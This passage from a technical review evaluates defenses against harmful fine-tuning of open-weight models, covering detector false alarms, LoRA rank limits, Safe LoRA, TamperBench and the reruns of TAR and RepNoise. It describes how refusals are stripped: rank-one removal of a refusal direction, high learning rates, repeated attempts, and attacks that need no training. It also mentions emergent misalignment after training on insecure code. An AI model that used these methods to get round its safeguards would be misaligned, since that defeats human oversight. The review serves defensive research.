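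Catching more harmful jobs would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct, which would be 34% even with a perfect catch rate. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to about 90%. With the 56.2% catch rate and 1% false-alarm rate that Egler and colleagues measured, the provider would get about 155 alarms, 56 of them correct, and miss 44 harmful jobs.

A provider that rejected every flagged job would therefore turn away about two legitimate customers for each attacker. It could instead ask flagged customers for an explanation or run a more expensive audit. Reviewing 293 jobs out of 10,000 is manageable, though it delays those customers and may require someone to look at confidential data.

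A larger share of alarms would be correct if the detector looked for accidental damage, which is probably much more common than attacks. If 2,000 of the 10,000 jobs would weaken the model's refusals, the same detector would raise 2,060 alarms, and 92% of them would be correct. For most of these jobs, repairing the damage would make more sense than rejecting the job.

An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which customers get the false alarms. If all 198 fell on 1,000 jobs from hospitals and security firms, about a fifth of those customers' jobs would trigger one. Llama Guard's results on sound medical and financial advice show that errors can cluster this way.

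Tests on general data will not reveal such clusters. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that a detector based on internal activity wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average. Its seven test sets covered subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but none consisted of patient notes, contracts or security reports. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a more demanding test that uses harmless cybersecurity requests resembling attacks, selected and labeled by security experts. That test covers requests to a finished model, but detectors of harmful training need the same kind of test, with real datasets from medicine, law and security.

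### When nobody can look

The developer of an open-weight model can't run any of these checks on a user's training or ask the user to explain an alarm. A detector inside the model would therefore have to block training automatically, and each false alarm would make a harmless project fail.

Protections such as SEAM need no detector, but they still need harmful and harmless gradients to differ at the released weights. SEAM's results suggest that gradients from openly harmful answers often do differ from harmless ones. In Reddy and colleagues' test, gradients from insecure code differed only slightly or not at all in the original models. Their method looked only at compressed gradients from the last few layers, so a usable difference might exist elsewhere, or a developer might be able to create one. Without a usable difference, a barrier that stopped training on insecure code would also stop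 training on secure code.

An honest user who has the weights can run these detectors themselves. A hospital could score its notes with DataShield before training, or compare the model's internal activity before and after training, without showing its records to anyone. If a detector raised a false alarm, the hospital would only have to check the flagged notes, and it could keep any it needed.

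## Whether limiting users to low-rank adapters limits harm

A provider could limit how much any customer's training can change the model, rather than try to detect harmful training. One way is to allow only small low-rank adapters. The hope is that a small adapter is large enough to add a writing style or a specialist skill, but too small to undo the model's safety training.

### What the rank limits

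A language model keeps most of its weights in large matrices, which transform its internal state at each layer. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W, and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. The trainer chooses r, the rank. BA is usually multiplied by a fixed scaling factor.

W contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B together contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. Training only A and B saves a lot of memory. Full fine-tuning of a model with 70 billion weights needs more than 560 gigabytes, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

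The rank also limits the kind of change an adapter can make. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the effect on an internal state x is

W′x = Wx + b(a · x)

A rank-1 adapter measures one feature of the hidden state and adds a fixed direction, b, to the matrix's output in proportion to that feature. A rank-16 adapter has 16 such pairs of features and directions for each matrix. Because training can make b any length, a low rank limits the number of directions in which the output can change, but not the size of the change.

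### What small adapters can learn

The paper that introduced LoRA reported that adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning, but later tests on harder tasks found a gap. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. With full fine-tuning, the model scored 26.3% on a set of programming problems. With the best adapter, which had a rank of 256, it scored 22.4%, a level full fine-tuning had almost reached after 4 billion tokens. The gap closed on a smaller dataset of 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, but only at high rank. Rank 256 matched full fine-tuning at about 50%, while after four epochs rank 64 reached 41.7% and rank 16 reached 35.8%.

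*LoRA Without Regret*, published by Thinking Machines in 2025, reported results more favorable to adapters. It tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models, with a separate search for the best learning rate in each case. On small and medium datasets, adapters learned as much as full fine-tuning from the same number of examples, which is close to what the trainability condition requires. The adapters had to cover all the model's layers and have enough capacity for the dataset to match full fine-tuning. Adapters attached only to the attention matrices, which combine information from different parts of the text, learned more slowly. Adapters too small for the dataset kept learning, but less efficiently.

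*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured the storage capacity of adapters by training them on random tokens. Random text has no patterns, so a model can predict it only by storing it. On a very small model, LoRA adapters held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen models held 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained weight. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), which used meaningful text, also found that an adapter's capacity is finite and grows with its rank.

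These figures allow a rough estimate of which projects a rank limit would affect. According to Thinking Machines, memorizing ordinary text takes about one bit per token, and an adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has about 2.7 million weights per unit of rank. At 2 bits per weight, each unit of rank can hold about 5.5 million bits. The table assumes 200 tokens per harmful example and 500 per clinic note.

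| Training data | Tokens | Rank needed to memorize it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 20,000 | 1, with more than 99% to spare |
| 500 clinic notes | 250,000 | 1, with about 95% to spare |
| Papers used to attack the models in *Deep Ignorance* | about 150 million | about 27 |
| Basque documents | 3.5 billion | about 640 |

A rank-16 adapter could hold only about a fortieth of the Basque text. This estimate understates what the adapter could learn, since learning a language doesn't require memorizing every document, and nobody has tested the Basque project at different ranks. But it is consistent with Biderman and colleagues' experiments, in which adapters lagged behind full fine-tuning when trained on billions of tokens but could match it when trained on tens of millions.

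Some training needs far less capacity than even the smallest ordinary adapter provides. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 196 numbers using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 53.2%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%.

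They explain this by how little information a reward carries. A right-or-wrong score provides at most one bit per attempt, whereas a written example makes the model learn every token, including irrelevant details. With 13 trained parameters, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while training on examples raised it to 83%. The model must also have been able to solve many of the problems already, because otherwise there would have been few correct answers to reward. Capacity therefore matters much less for bringing out an ability the model has than for adding one it lacks.

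### Why removing refusals takes so little capacity

Some findings suggest that adapters could protect safety training. Biderman and colleagues found that models trained with adapters kept more of their earlier abilities than fully fine-tuned ones. After training on the programming questions, a rank-64 model averaged 50.9% on three tests of common sense and science, compared with 41.4% for a fully fine-tuned model. If models lose refusals as they forget other skills, adapters should reduce that loss too. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found the same advantage when both methods had learned the task equally well, but the advantage disappeared at high learning rates. For image generators, *SPQR* (2025) reports that adapters generally weakened safeguards less than broader fine-tuning, and that the damage grew as the rank rose from 4 to 16.

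A language model's refusals depend on very little of its internal activity. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared internal states for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction in these states that controlled refusal. Suppressing it made the model answer harmful requests, and strengthening it made the model refuse harmless ones. They could also suppress it permanently with a rank-one change to the weight matrices, with little effect on other abilities. Any limit on adapter rank that allows training also allows rank-one changes like this one.

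Later research found that refusal is more complicated than this account, but not much harder to remove. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions. Five dimensions would still fit easily within a rank-16 adapter. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found different directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with a crime or to answer an incomplete question. Strengthening any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it worded the refusal. Suppressing the safety direction left some refusals of incomplete or impossible requests, but these are not the refusals that prevent harm.

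Direct tests confirm that small adapters are enough to remove most of a model's refusals. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, rank-16 adapters trained on 100 harmful examples cut refusals of harmful requests from over 90% to 6% or less in all six models tested. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared the effects of rank and learning rate on a model with ordinary safety training. At rank 32 and a low learning rate, the model complied with 1.3% of harmful requests after harmful training. Quadrupling the rank raised this to 8.9%, but a learning rate five times higher raised it to 67.5%. A provider would therefore have prevented much more harm by capping the learning rate than by capping the rank.

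Adapters trained for ordinary purposes can also weaken refusals. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that such training raised average rates of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used adapters but found little lasting change in their two largest models. In the same study, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, which started out fairly unsafe, became safer. The choice of model and data evidently matters more than the use of an adapter.

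A provider can also use the small capacity of low-rank adapters to restore refusals. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used adapters to teach reasoning models to refuse, because full fine-tuning had damaged their reasoning. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), the safety adapter's rank made only a slight difference.

#### When a lower rank does more damage

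A tight limit on rank can even make some training more harmful. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment. At rank 1, 10.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, and was about 0.3% with full fine-tuning.

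One proposed explanation is that a very small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a malicious persona already in the model that also writes insecure code. The pattern did not appear in Qwen models with 7 or 14 billion weights, where misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank. It also depends on the data, since training on openly bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32-billion-weight model's answers misaligned even under full fine-tuning. A provider therefore can't assume that the smallest adapter is the safest.

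### Limiting the direction of the change

If size doesn't separate harmful changes from useful ones, direction might. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, correct an adapter after training, using the difference between a chat model and the base model from which its developer made it:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

This difference shows how the developer's instruction and safety training moved the weights. Safe LoRA uses it to build another matrix, C, and applies C to the adapter's update ΔW = BA:

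C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, with ΔW replaced by CΔW

where ‖V‖ measures the overall size of V. This keeps more of the update in directions where the developer's training changed the weights most. To limit the cost to the customer's task, Safe LoRA makes the replacement only in layers where the similarity between ΔW and CΔW falls below a threshold τ.

For example, suppose the developer's training moved the weights only along the first of two directions. An update of (3, 4) then projects to (3, 0), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.6. With τ at 0.5, the method keeps (3, 4), but with τ at 0.7 it uses (3, 0) instead and loses anything useful the customer's training had put in the second component.

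After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 100 harmful examples, Safe LoRA reduced its harmfulness score to 1.055 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). The corrected model scored 6.34 out of 10 for conversation. Safe LoRA had to change about 11% of the layers in Llama-2 but up to 35% in Llama-3. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tuned the threshold from 0.1 to 1.0 when it later compared Safe LoRA with its own method. Hsu and colleagues also attached their adapters to only two of the attention matrices in each layer, which Thinking Machines found slows useful learning.

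#### Whether a separate safety direction exists

Safe LoRA assumes that the difference between the two models points specifically toward safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They trained some copies on mathematics and others on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay along the main directions of the difference. This preserved more of the mathematical skill than keeping random directions did, but it also preserved more of the harmfulness.

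They then trained models on a mixture with 20% harmful data and removed those directions from the update. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together, and accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions. They conclude that any training has a strong effect in these directions, so a defense based on them limits how much the model changes regardless of whether the change is good.

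*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* supports part of this conclusion with experiments that compared a projection like Safe LoRA's with shrinking the whole update by the same amount. The projection restored more refusals after ordinary harmful training, so direction carried some useful information. When the attacker had prepared for the defense, the projection did no better than shrinking.

#### Newer methods and their costs

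Newer methods try to lose less of the customer's training. *CSULoRA* (2026) calculates the safe update closest to the one the customer trained. On mostly harmless data with a few unsafe examples, it made attacks much less successful and kept most of the improvement on the task. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) prunes an adapter according to its distance from a safety-related subspace. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) applies the constraint during training. It treats the problem as minimizing the customer's loss while the model's responses to harmful prompts stay as they were:

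minimize L_customer(W + BA), with f(x; W + BA) ≈ f(x; W) for harmful prompts x

where f is the model's response. The cost depends on how many of the adapters that suit the customer's task also satisfy the second condition.

How much of the benefit of fine-tuning remains after a repair can depend on how it is measured. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* describes a repair that removes the few strongest directions from a trained adapter. On adapters trained with some harmful data, the lightest repair that worked preserved 98% of the improvement in predicting the task's text, but only 28% of the improvement in how closely the model's written answers matched reference answers, which a customer would probably notice more.

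The success of this repair also depended on how the customer trained the model. Removing two directions restored 99% of Llama-3.1-8B's original refusal rate after short training on the attention matrices. The figure fell to 74% when the adapter covered more matrices and to 35% when training ran for eight epochs instead of three. Covering more matrices and training for longer are ordinary choices for a customer with a demanding task. An attacker who prepared for the repair defeated it completely.

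A provider can also decide which layers the customer may train. In the same study, freezing the lower 18 of Llama's 32 layers kept the refusal rate at 74–92% when 5% of the training examples were harmful, and the adapter still learned its task. When 15% were harmful, the refusal rate fell to 8–14%, because training had disrupted refusals in the layers that were not frozen. Freezing layers may therefore protect a customer whose data includes a few harmful examples, but not a provider whose customer can choose how many to include.

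*HyperSafe* leaves the adapter unrestricted and adds a small network, 3–4% the size of the model, when the fine-tuned model is in use. This cut harmful answers to below 1% on all 12 datasets and changed task accuracy by at most one percentage point. Like the other repairs, it protects a model only if the operator chooses to use it.

### Who can enforce a rank limit

Someone who downloads a model can train an adapter of any rank or train every weight. Even if cost limited most people to adapters, that would not protect the model's refusals. The TAR defense was also less reliable against adapter training than against many full fine-tuning attacks.

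A fine-tuning service can limit users to low-rank adapters because it runs the training. A model owner who uses offsite tuning could refuse to attach anything above a certain rank. Many services also have a commercial reason to prefer adapters, because one server can hold a single copy of the model and switch between many customers' adapters. timkellogg.me's *ThinkyMachines* (2025) describes Tinker as a service built on adapter training.

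The provider would have to apply the limit to the customer's total training, not to each job, because two rank-16 adapters added together can make a change of rank 32. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* recommends dividing knowledge among many small adapters to store more of it efficiently, so an honest customer might use several adapters as readily as an attacker would.

Even an enforced rank limit would restrict only large changes to a model, whether they are harmful or useful. Rank 16 gives an adapter ample capacity to learn to process clinic notes or to stop refusing requests, but it would hinder the Basque project. The limit could add some protection to a model that lacks dangerous knowledge, because an attacker teaching it from a large collection of papers might run out of capacity. It would do little against an attacker with a small dataset, like the 1,020 questions that raised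 the filtered model's WMDP score above 60%. It would fully constrain a laboratory that wanted to teach the same model virology from its own archive of papers.

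## How protected models fare in testing, and what ordinary users lose

Most results for these protections come from the teams that designed them, who tend to test the kinds of attacks their method was built to resist. Attackers can try anything, so tests by other researchers give a better idea of how well a protection holds. Some of these tests also show the drawbacks for users who aren't trying to remove the protection.

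### TamperBench's search for the worst case

*TamperBench*, the broadest comparison, covers 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights each. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams hardened and released, including the TAR model.

The researchers tampered with each model in nine ways. Six involved training it on harmful data, two involved training it on harmless text, and one altered its internal states while it was running. For each kind of training they made 40 attempts with different settings. They then chose the settings c that

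maximize H(c), subject to A(c) ≥ 0.9 A₀

where H is the harm score after tampering, A is the score on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and A₀ is the same model's MMLU-Pro score before tampering. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the model complies with harmful requests in specific, convincing detail. The cap on lost ability excludes attacks that wreck the model. Without the cap, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful had dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, and would have been of little use to an attacker.

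Every model, including the five hardened ones, reached a worst-case harm score above 0.74. The ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88. A version hardened with CRL, which groups the model's internal states for harmful requests so that it can't answer them in detail, reached 0.87. The version hardened with TAR did better, at 0.76. In a smaller trial on larger models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after harmful adapter training, so its size did not protect it.

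TAR's advantage is hard to interpret because the cap is relative to each model's starting point. Before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for ordinary Llama. An attack on TAR could therefore count as a success while leaving a much weaker model than an attack on ordinary Llama would. TAR's low starting capability hinders attackers, but it also limits everyone else who downloads the model.

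The team also rebuilt seven defenses from their published descriptions and applied them to three models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average harm score after attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The rebuilt defenses used the default settings from the original papers, which may not suit every model.

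Tuning the defenses' settings helped only against a weak attack. The researchers limited an attacker to 64 training steps and a dataset with 2% harmful examples, then searched for the Booster and TAR settings that best resisted it. Tuned Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, every defense, tuned or untuned, ended with a harm score of 0.82 or higher.

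*TamperBench* can test filtered models, but these experiments covered only protections for refusals. They don't show how well a model withstands an attacker who has to teach it something new.

#### Results for harmless fine-tuning

The two harmless kinds of training used 1,350 passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books. The average harm score was 0.35 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.26 for its CRL version. CRL therefore gave some protection against accidental harm, though it was almost useless against malicious training.

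These scores are higher than a typical customer should expect. The researchers used the same search as for the attacks, so each score comes from whichever of the 40 attempts did the most harm within the cap. A company that adapts a model chooses the settings that work best for its own task, and those settings may do much less damage. Comparing 0.35 with 0.26 is still fair because both models went through the same search.

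### Rerunning the developers' own tests

Doubts about these defenses go back to 2024. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and RepNoise using the models their developers had released. Xiangyu Qi also led the 2023 experiments in which fine-tuning on ten examples broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

The researchers first repeated the original attacks with the original software, changing only the order of the training examples, which RepNoise's developers had always kept the same. Over five random orders, the average result varied widely, and at two of the three learning rates the worst run left the RepNoise model about as harmful as an unprotected one. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. In the reruns, the best of five attempts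 at each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the original model's score before protection.

An attacker can simply try again. If a single run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. This is why Qi and colleagues object to averaging TAR's resistance over 28 attacks. In the biosecurity tests, 20 of the 28 attacks used the same kind of training on the same data with different settings, and an attacker would keep whichever worked best.

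Some of the attacks on TAR had failed because it made the gradients enormous in the first few steps, which destabilized training. Standard ways of keeping training stable largely removed this obstacle. Careful trainers use these techniques anyway, so an honest user could weaken the protection without trying to.

Training on harmless data also restored much of what the defenses were meant to remove. When the researchers trained the TAR model on biology text that its developers had meant it to retain, its score on hazardous biology largely recovered. A biology laboratory could undo the safeguard this way without noticing. In TAR's own tests, training on economics had left that score near chance, but economics is a more distant subject and the learning rate was lower. RepNoise largely failed after training on 100 harmless examples, although these were not typical customer data. One set gave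 the model a new persona, and the other was chosen because its examples tend to weaken refusals.

#### TAR's revised claim

Qi and colleagues tested two versions of the TAR biosecurity model. The first scored near chance on WMDP in the standard format, but above 45% when they presented the questions as a chat and read the full answers. The second, which they used for most tests at the request of TAR's developers, no longer had this weakness but had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

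The claim for TAR also became more modest. Qi and colleagues report that an early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 training steps. In the version published in 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps and acknowledge useful discussions with five of the researchers who had re-examined their work.

Casper and colleagues see a similar gap across the field. Developers often report that a defense withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at most for defenses added after pretraining. The difference in units may explain part of the gap, because 10,000 examples in batches of 32 make only about 310 steps. But much of the gap remains when developers count steps, as they did in the early claim for TAR.

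Even a defense that takes several thousand fine-tuning steps to break might not stop many people, since Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also found that developers seldom test their models against such attacks. As of March 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release.

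Qi and colleagues recommend that developers claim only what they have tested, and they compare this to the ratings for safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model would list the data, the training methods and the number of attempts that its protection withstood.

### Attacks that involve no training

Attackers can also defeat a defense against fine-tuning without fine-tuning the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) protected Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with TAR or SEAM, then used two well-known techniques for bypassing refusals. Neither technique calculates gradients or trains the model, so neither sets off SEAM's trap.

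The more effective technique raised the success rate of harmful requests against SEAM on Llama-3.1-8B from 2% or less to between 73% and 96%, depending on the test set. TAR held up better. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests, the rate rose from 5% to 26%, compared with 85% for the model without either defense. Its results on HarmBench, another set, are less clear because the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what should be the same attack.

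These rates count a request as successful if any of up to 96 variations of the technique worked on it, so a single attempt would succeed less often. But just ten variations, chosen in advance, achieved 85% of the full success rate on average.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports a similar weakness in three other models: one with a self-destructive safeguard, one with pretraining designed for safety, and Qwen3.5-9B. All the attacks required fewer resources than fine-tuning and caused large increases in harmful answers.

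Kuo and colleagues trace the problem to knowledge that remains in the model after it learns to refuse. They propose adding one of these techniques to the attacks a developer simulates during protection. Doing so lowered the success rates by 10% to 20%. A model trained on filtered data would be less vulnerable on subjects it never learned.

An attacker can avoid a defense that works only against training if the model can already give the answers they want, but a company that wants to teach the model a new skill can't.

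### AntiDote's claims

Newer defenses are meant to withstand more varied attacks. *AntiDote*, by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, replaces the simulated fine-tuning in methods such as TAR with a second neural network that learns to attack the model. This network takes the model's internal activity on a harmful request as input and produces a low-rank adapter intended to make the model comply. The model is then trained to resist the adapter, and training alternates between the two networks.

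Both train on harmful requests x paired with a safe answer y_s and a harmful answer y_h. With the hostile adapter attached, the model minimizes

−log σ(π(y_s | x) − π(y_h | x))

where π is the logarithm of the probability it gives an answer and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the model strongly prefers the safe answer. The attacking network tries to reverse that preference. Generating an adapter takes much less computation than simulating a whole fine-tuning run, which lets the model face a changing opponent at a reasonable cost.

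The model also trains on ordinary tasks, with the hostile adapter removed, to preserve its general ability. Sanyal and colleagues argue that this keeps the two goals from interfering with each other.

AntiDote was tested on ten models with up to 27 billion weights, which were fine-tuned on data that was 20% harmful. It gave the lowest harmful score on nine of the ten. On Gemma-3-27B, the harmful score was 9.8%, compared with 44.2% for a model given only ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy on the useful task rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.3%.

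None of the independent evaluations described here included AntiDote, and there is reason to be cautious about its results. Booster also did well in the same experiment, with a harmful score of 13.5% on Gemma-3-27B, but in *TamperBench*, which used other models, it gave almost no protection against training on purely harmful data. The experiment with AntiDote used a mixture with 20% harmful examples, which resembles a customer's contaminated data more than a determined attacker's.

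### Ability lost before customization

Users who never fine-tune the model they download still lose whatever ability a protection removes at the start. This loss is best documented for TAR. Part of its low MMLU-Pro score came from failing to follow instructions, since the model left out the letter of its chosen answer in 22% of responses. When *TamperBench* used another model to grade the answers by meaning, the score rose from 18% to only 24%, so most of the loss was in ability.

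Qi and colleagues also found that TAR performed noticeably worse when tested on a wider range of tasks than its developers had used, and that it answered some harmful requests the original model would have refused. A user of the biosecurity version could therefore get a model that is worse at harmless biology and less safe on other subjects.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, combine safety and ability in one measure and follow it throughout an attack. They trained 11 models on hazardous data for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The overall score is

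∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt

over the course of the attack. Multiplying the two means that a model can't earn a high score by being safe at one time and capable at another.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defense | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

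TAR ranked last of the 11 models, and Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defense, ranked first. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal states while it learns to refuse, scored only 0.005 higher than a slightly newer Llama with no defense. Each test used just 100 questions, so a difference that small means little.

TAR's scores suggest that the test partly measured whether it could answer in the required form. Its average safety of 0.917 means that it got only about 8% of the hazardous questions right, when guessing would get 25%. Its average capability of 0.144 is also very low for multiple-choice tests. A model that only lacked knowledge would score close to chance, while one that failed to give usable answers would score far below it. Such a model would be as useless to a company that downloaded it for customer support as it would be to an attacker.

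Such losses can also come from the data or settings a defender chooses. In *TamperBench*, a defense called CTRL reduced Llama's MMLU-Pro score from about 40% to 8%, but training on the same data without CTRL's procedure did similar damage. Models protected with tuned versions of Booster and TAR lost less ability than those protected with the default versions in five of six cases. For Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tuning cut the loss from 14 percentage points to 8. Better tuning can therefore spare users some of the loss, though 8 points is still a lot.

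### Evidence about harmless training

A model can score well before fine-tuning and still be untrainable. SpecDef, for example, barely changed a model's scores on general tests, but a user's first training run would break the model.

T-Vaccine, a defense designed for fine-tuning services, reduced Llama's MMLU-Pro score to between 7% and 9% before fine-tuning in *TamperBench*'s tests. *TamperBench* notes that T-Vaccine's developers measured usefulness after customers fine-tuned the model, so the defense may not have been meant to preserve it earlier. A low initial score would therefore be a poor reason to reject T-Vaccine for a service in which every customer fine-tunes the model.

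The table lists which harmless training the developers of the main defenses measured, and what they compared the protected model with.

| Defense | Harmless training measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-learned adversarial censoring | Identifying professions, which the protection had already taught | Unprotected model |
| TAR | Economics texts | None reported |
| SEAM | Film reviews, news topics, school mathematics, following instructions | Unprotected model |
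| BECON | Film reviews, news topics, school mathematics | Unprotected model |
| AntiDote | General knowledge, school mathematics, common sense, logic | Model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning |
| SpecDef | None, since it blocks all training | – |
| Gradient Immunity | None, only the share of harmless examples it let through | – |
| Document filtering in *Deep Ignorance* | Multiple-choice documents | Unfiltered model |
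| Token filtering by Rathi and Radford | Multiple-choice questions | Unfiltered model |

The existing comparisons, including those for SEAM and BECON, are mostly favorable. AntiDote averaged 66.4% after fine-tuning on its four tasks, compared with 66.2% for the control. It did slightly better in mathematics and slightly worse in logic. But 20% of the training data in that experiment was harmful, so the result doesn't show how the models would learn from clean data.

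None of these tests used a task as demanding as the Basque project, or compared the models' progress step by step.

*TamperBench* includes harmless training on books, but it doesn't measure how well a model learns from them. It measures how much of the model's MMLU-Pro score remains after training, so a protected model that learned nothing from the books would lose no points for it.

A better test could combine methods from both benchmarks. Researchers could train a protected model and its original on the same Basque text and test both every 100 steps, as Dahlgren and Muhamed do during attacks. Suppose the protected model reached a score of 62 after t₁ steps and the original reached it after t₂. Rosati and colleagues' definition of trainability limits the difference between t₁ and t₂. The researchers would also need to search for the best settings for each model, as *TamperBench* does for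 attackers. Otherwise, a protection that only required a different learning rate could appear to prevent learning.

### What users gain

Protection also benefits people who customize a model. Qi and colleagues consider a safeguard that survives training on harmless data to be progress, even if a determined attacker can still remove it, provided the developer makes that limit clear. A hospital that adapts a model to its clinic notes usually wants the model to keep refusing dangerous requests, and may have no one who knows how to test whether it does.

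The modest results look better for this purpose. CRL lowered the harm score after harmless training by about a quarter and left general ability almost unchanged. Tuned Booster protected Qwen3-8B well when 2% of the data were harmful, about the share that might slip into a company's customer-service records by mistake. SEAM and BECON also kept most of their protection when part of the training data was harmful.

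Whether built-in protection is worth its drawbacks depends on what the customer would otherwise do. A customer who tests the finished model may be able to repair it with little effort, as Guo and colleagues did with a few refusals. A customer who would skip testing gains more from built-in protection, but would have little reason to accept TAR's loss of general ability in exchange.

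## Fields where legitimate work needs hazardous knowledge

Some legitimate users need the knowledge that a protection is meant to keep out. A model that knows little about viruses works fine for customer support but might be much less useful to a vaccine laboratory. These users' training data can look just like an attacker's, which makes their work the hardest case for any method that tries to separate harmful from useful training.

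### Who needs restricted knowledge

Vaccine designers need to know which mutations would let a virus escape the antibodies a vaccine triggers. Virologists fine-tune models on viral proteins to study how viruses evolve, and *Decoding viral protein sequences by large language models* (2026) names real-time forecasting of pandemic risks as an eventual goal. Toxicologists study what makes a compound poisonous to predict which drugs or pesticides will hurt people. Security teams study attacks to find and repair the weaknesses those attacks exploit in their own software. Online moderation teams train filters on large collections of insults and threats.

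The toxicity filters are probably the easiest of these cases, because their training examples contain hateful messages but the model only has to label them. In a similar situation, SEAM's protection survived training on prompts that merely sounded dangerous. A data check based only on content would still reject the examples, as Ayala found when Microsoft's service stopped a job to train a classifier on violent material.

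Virology and toxicology are harder cases because researchers in these fields want a model that is good at hazardous subjects. The TAR paper warns that fine-tuning a protected model on data that includes anything from the restricted topic may damage the model. All of a virology laboratory's data may come from that topic.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The most direct evidence comes from specialized biological models, whose developers have tried leaving out dangerous data. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all forms of life. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, to keep the model from helping anyone design a human virus. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) notes that the exclusion weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses.

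Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether fine-tuning could undo the effect of excluding human-infecting viruses from Evo 2's training data. They fine-tuned the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria, which Evo 2's developers had kept in the training data.

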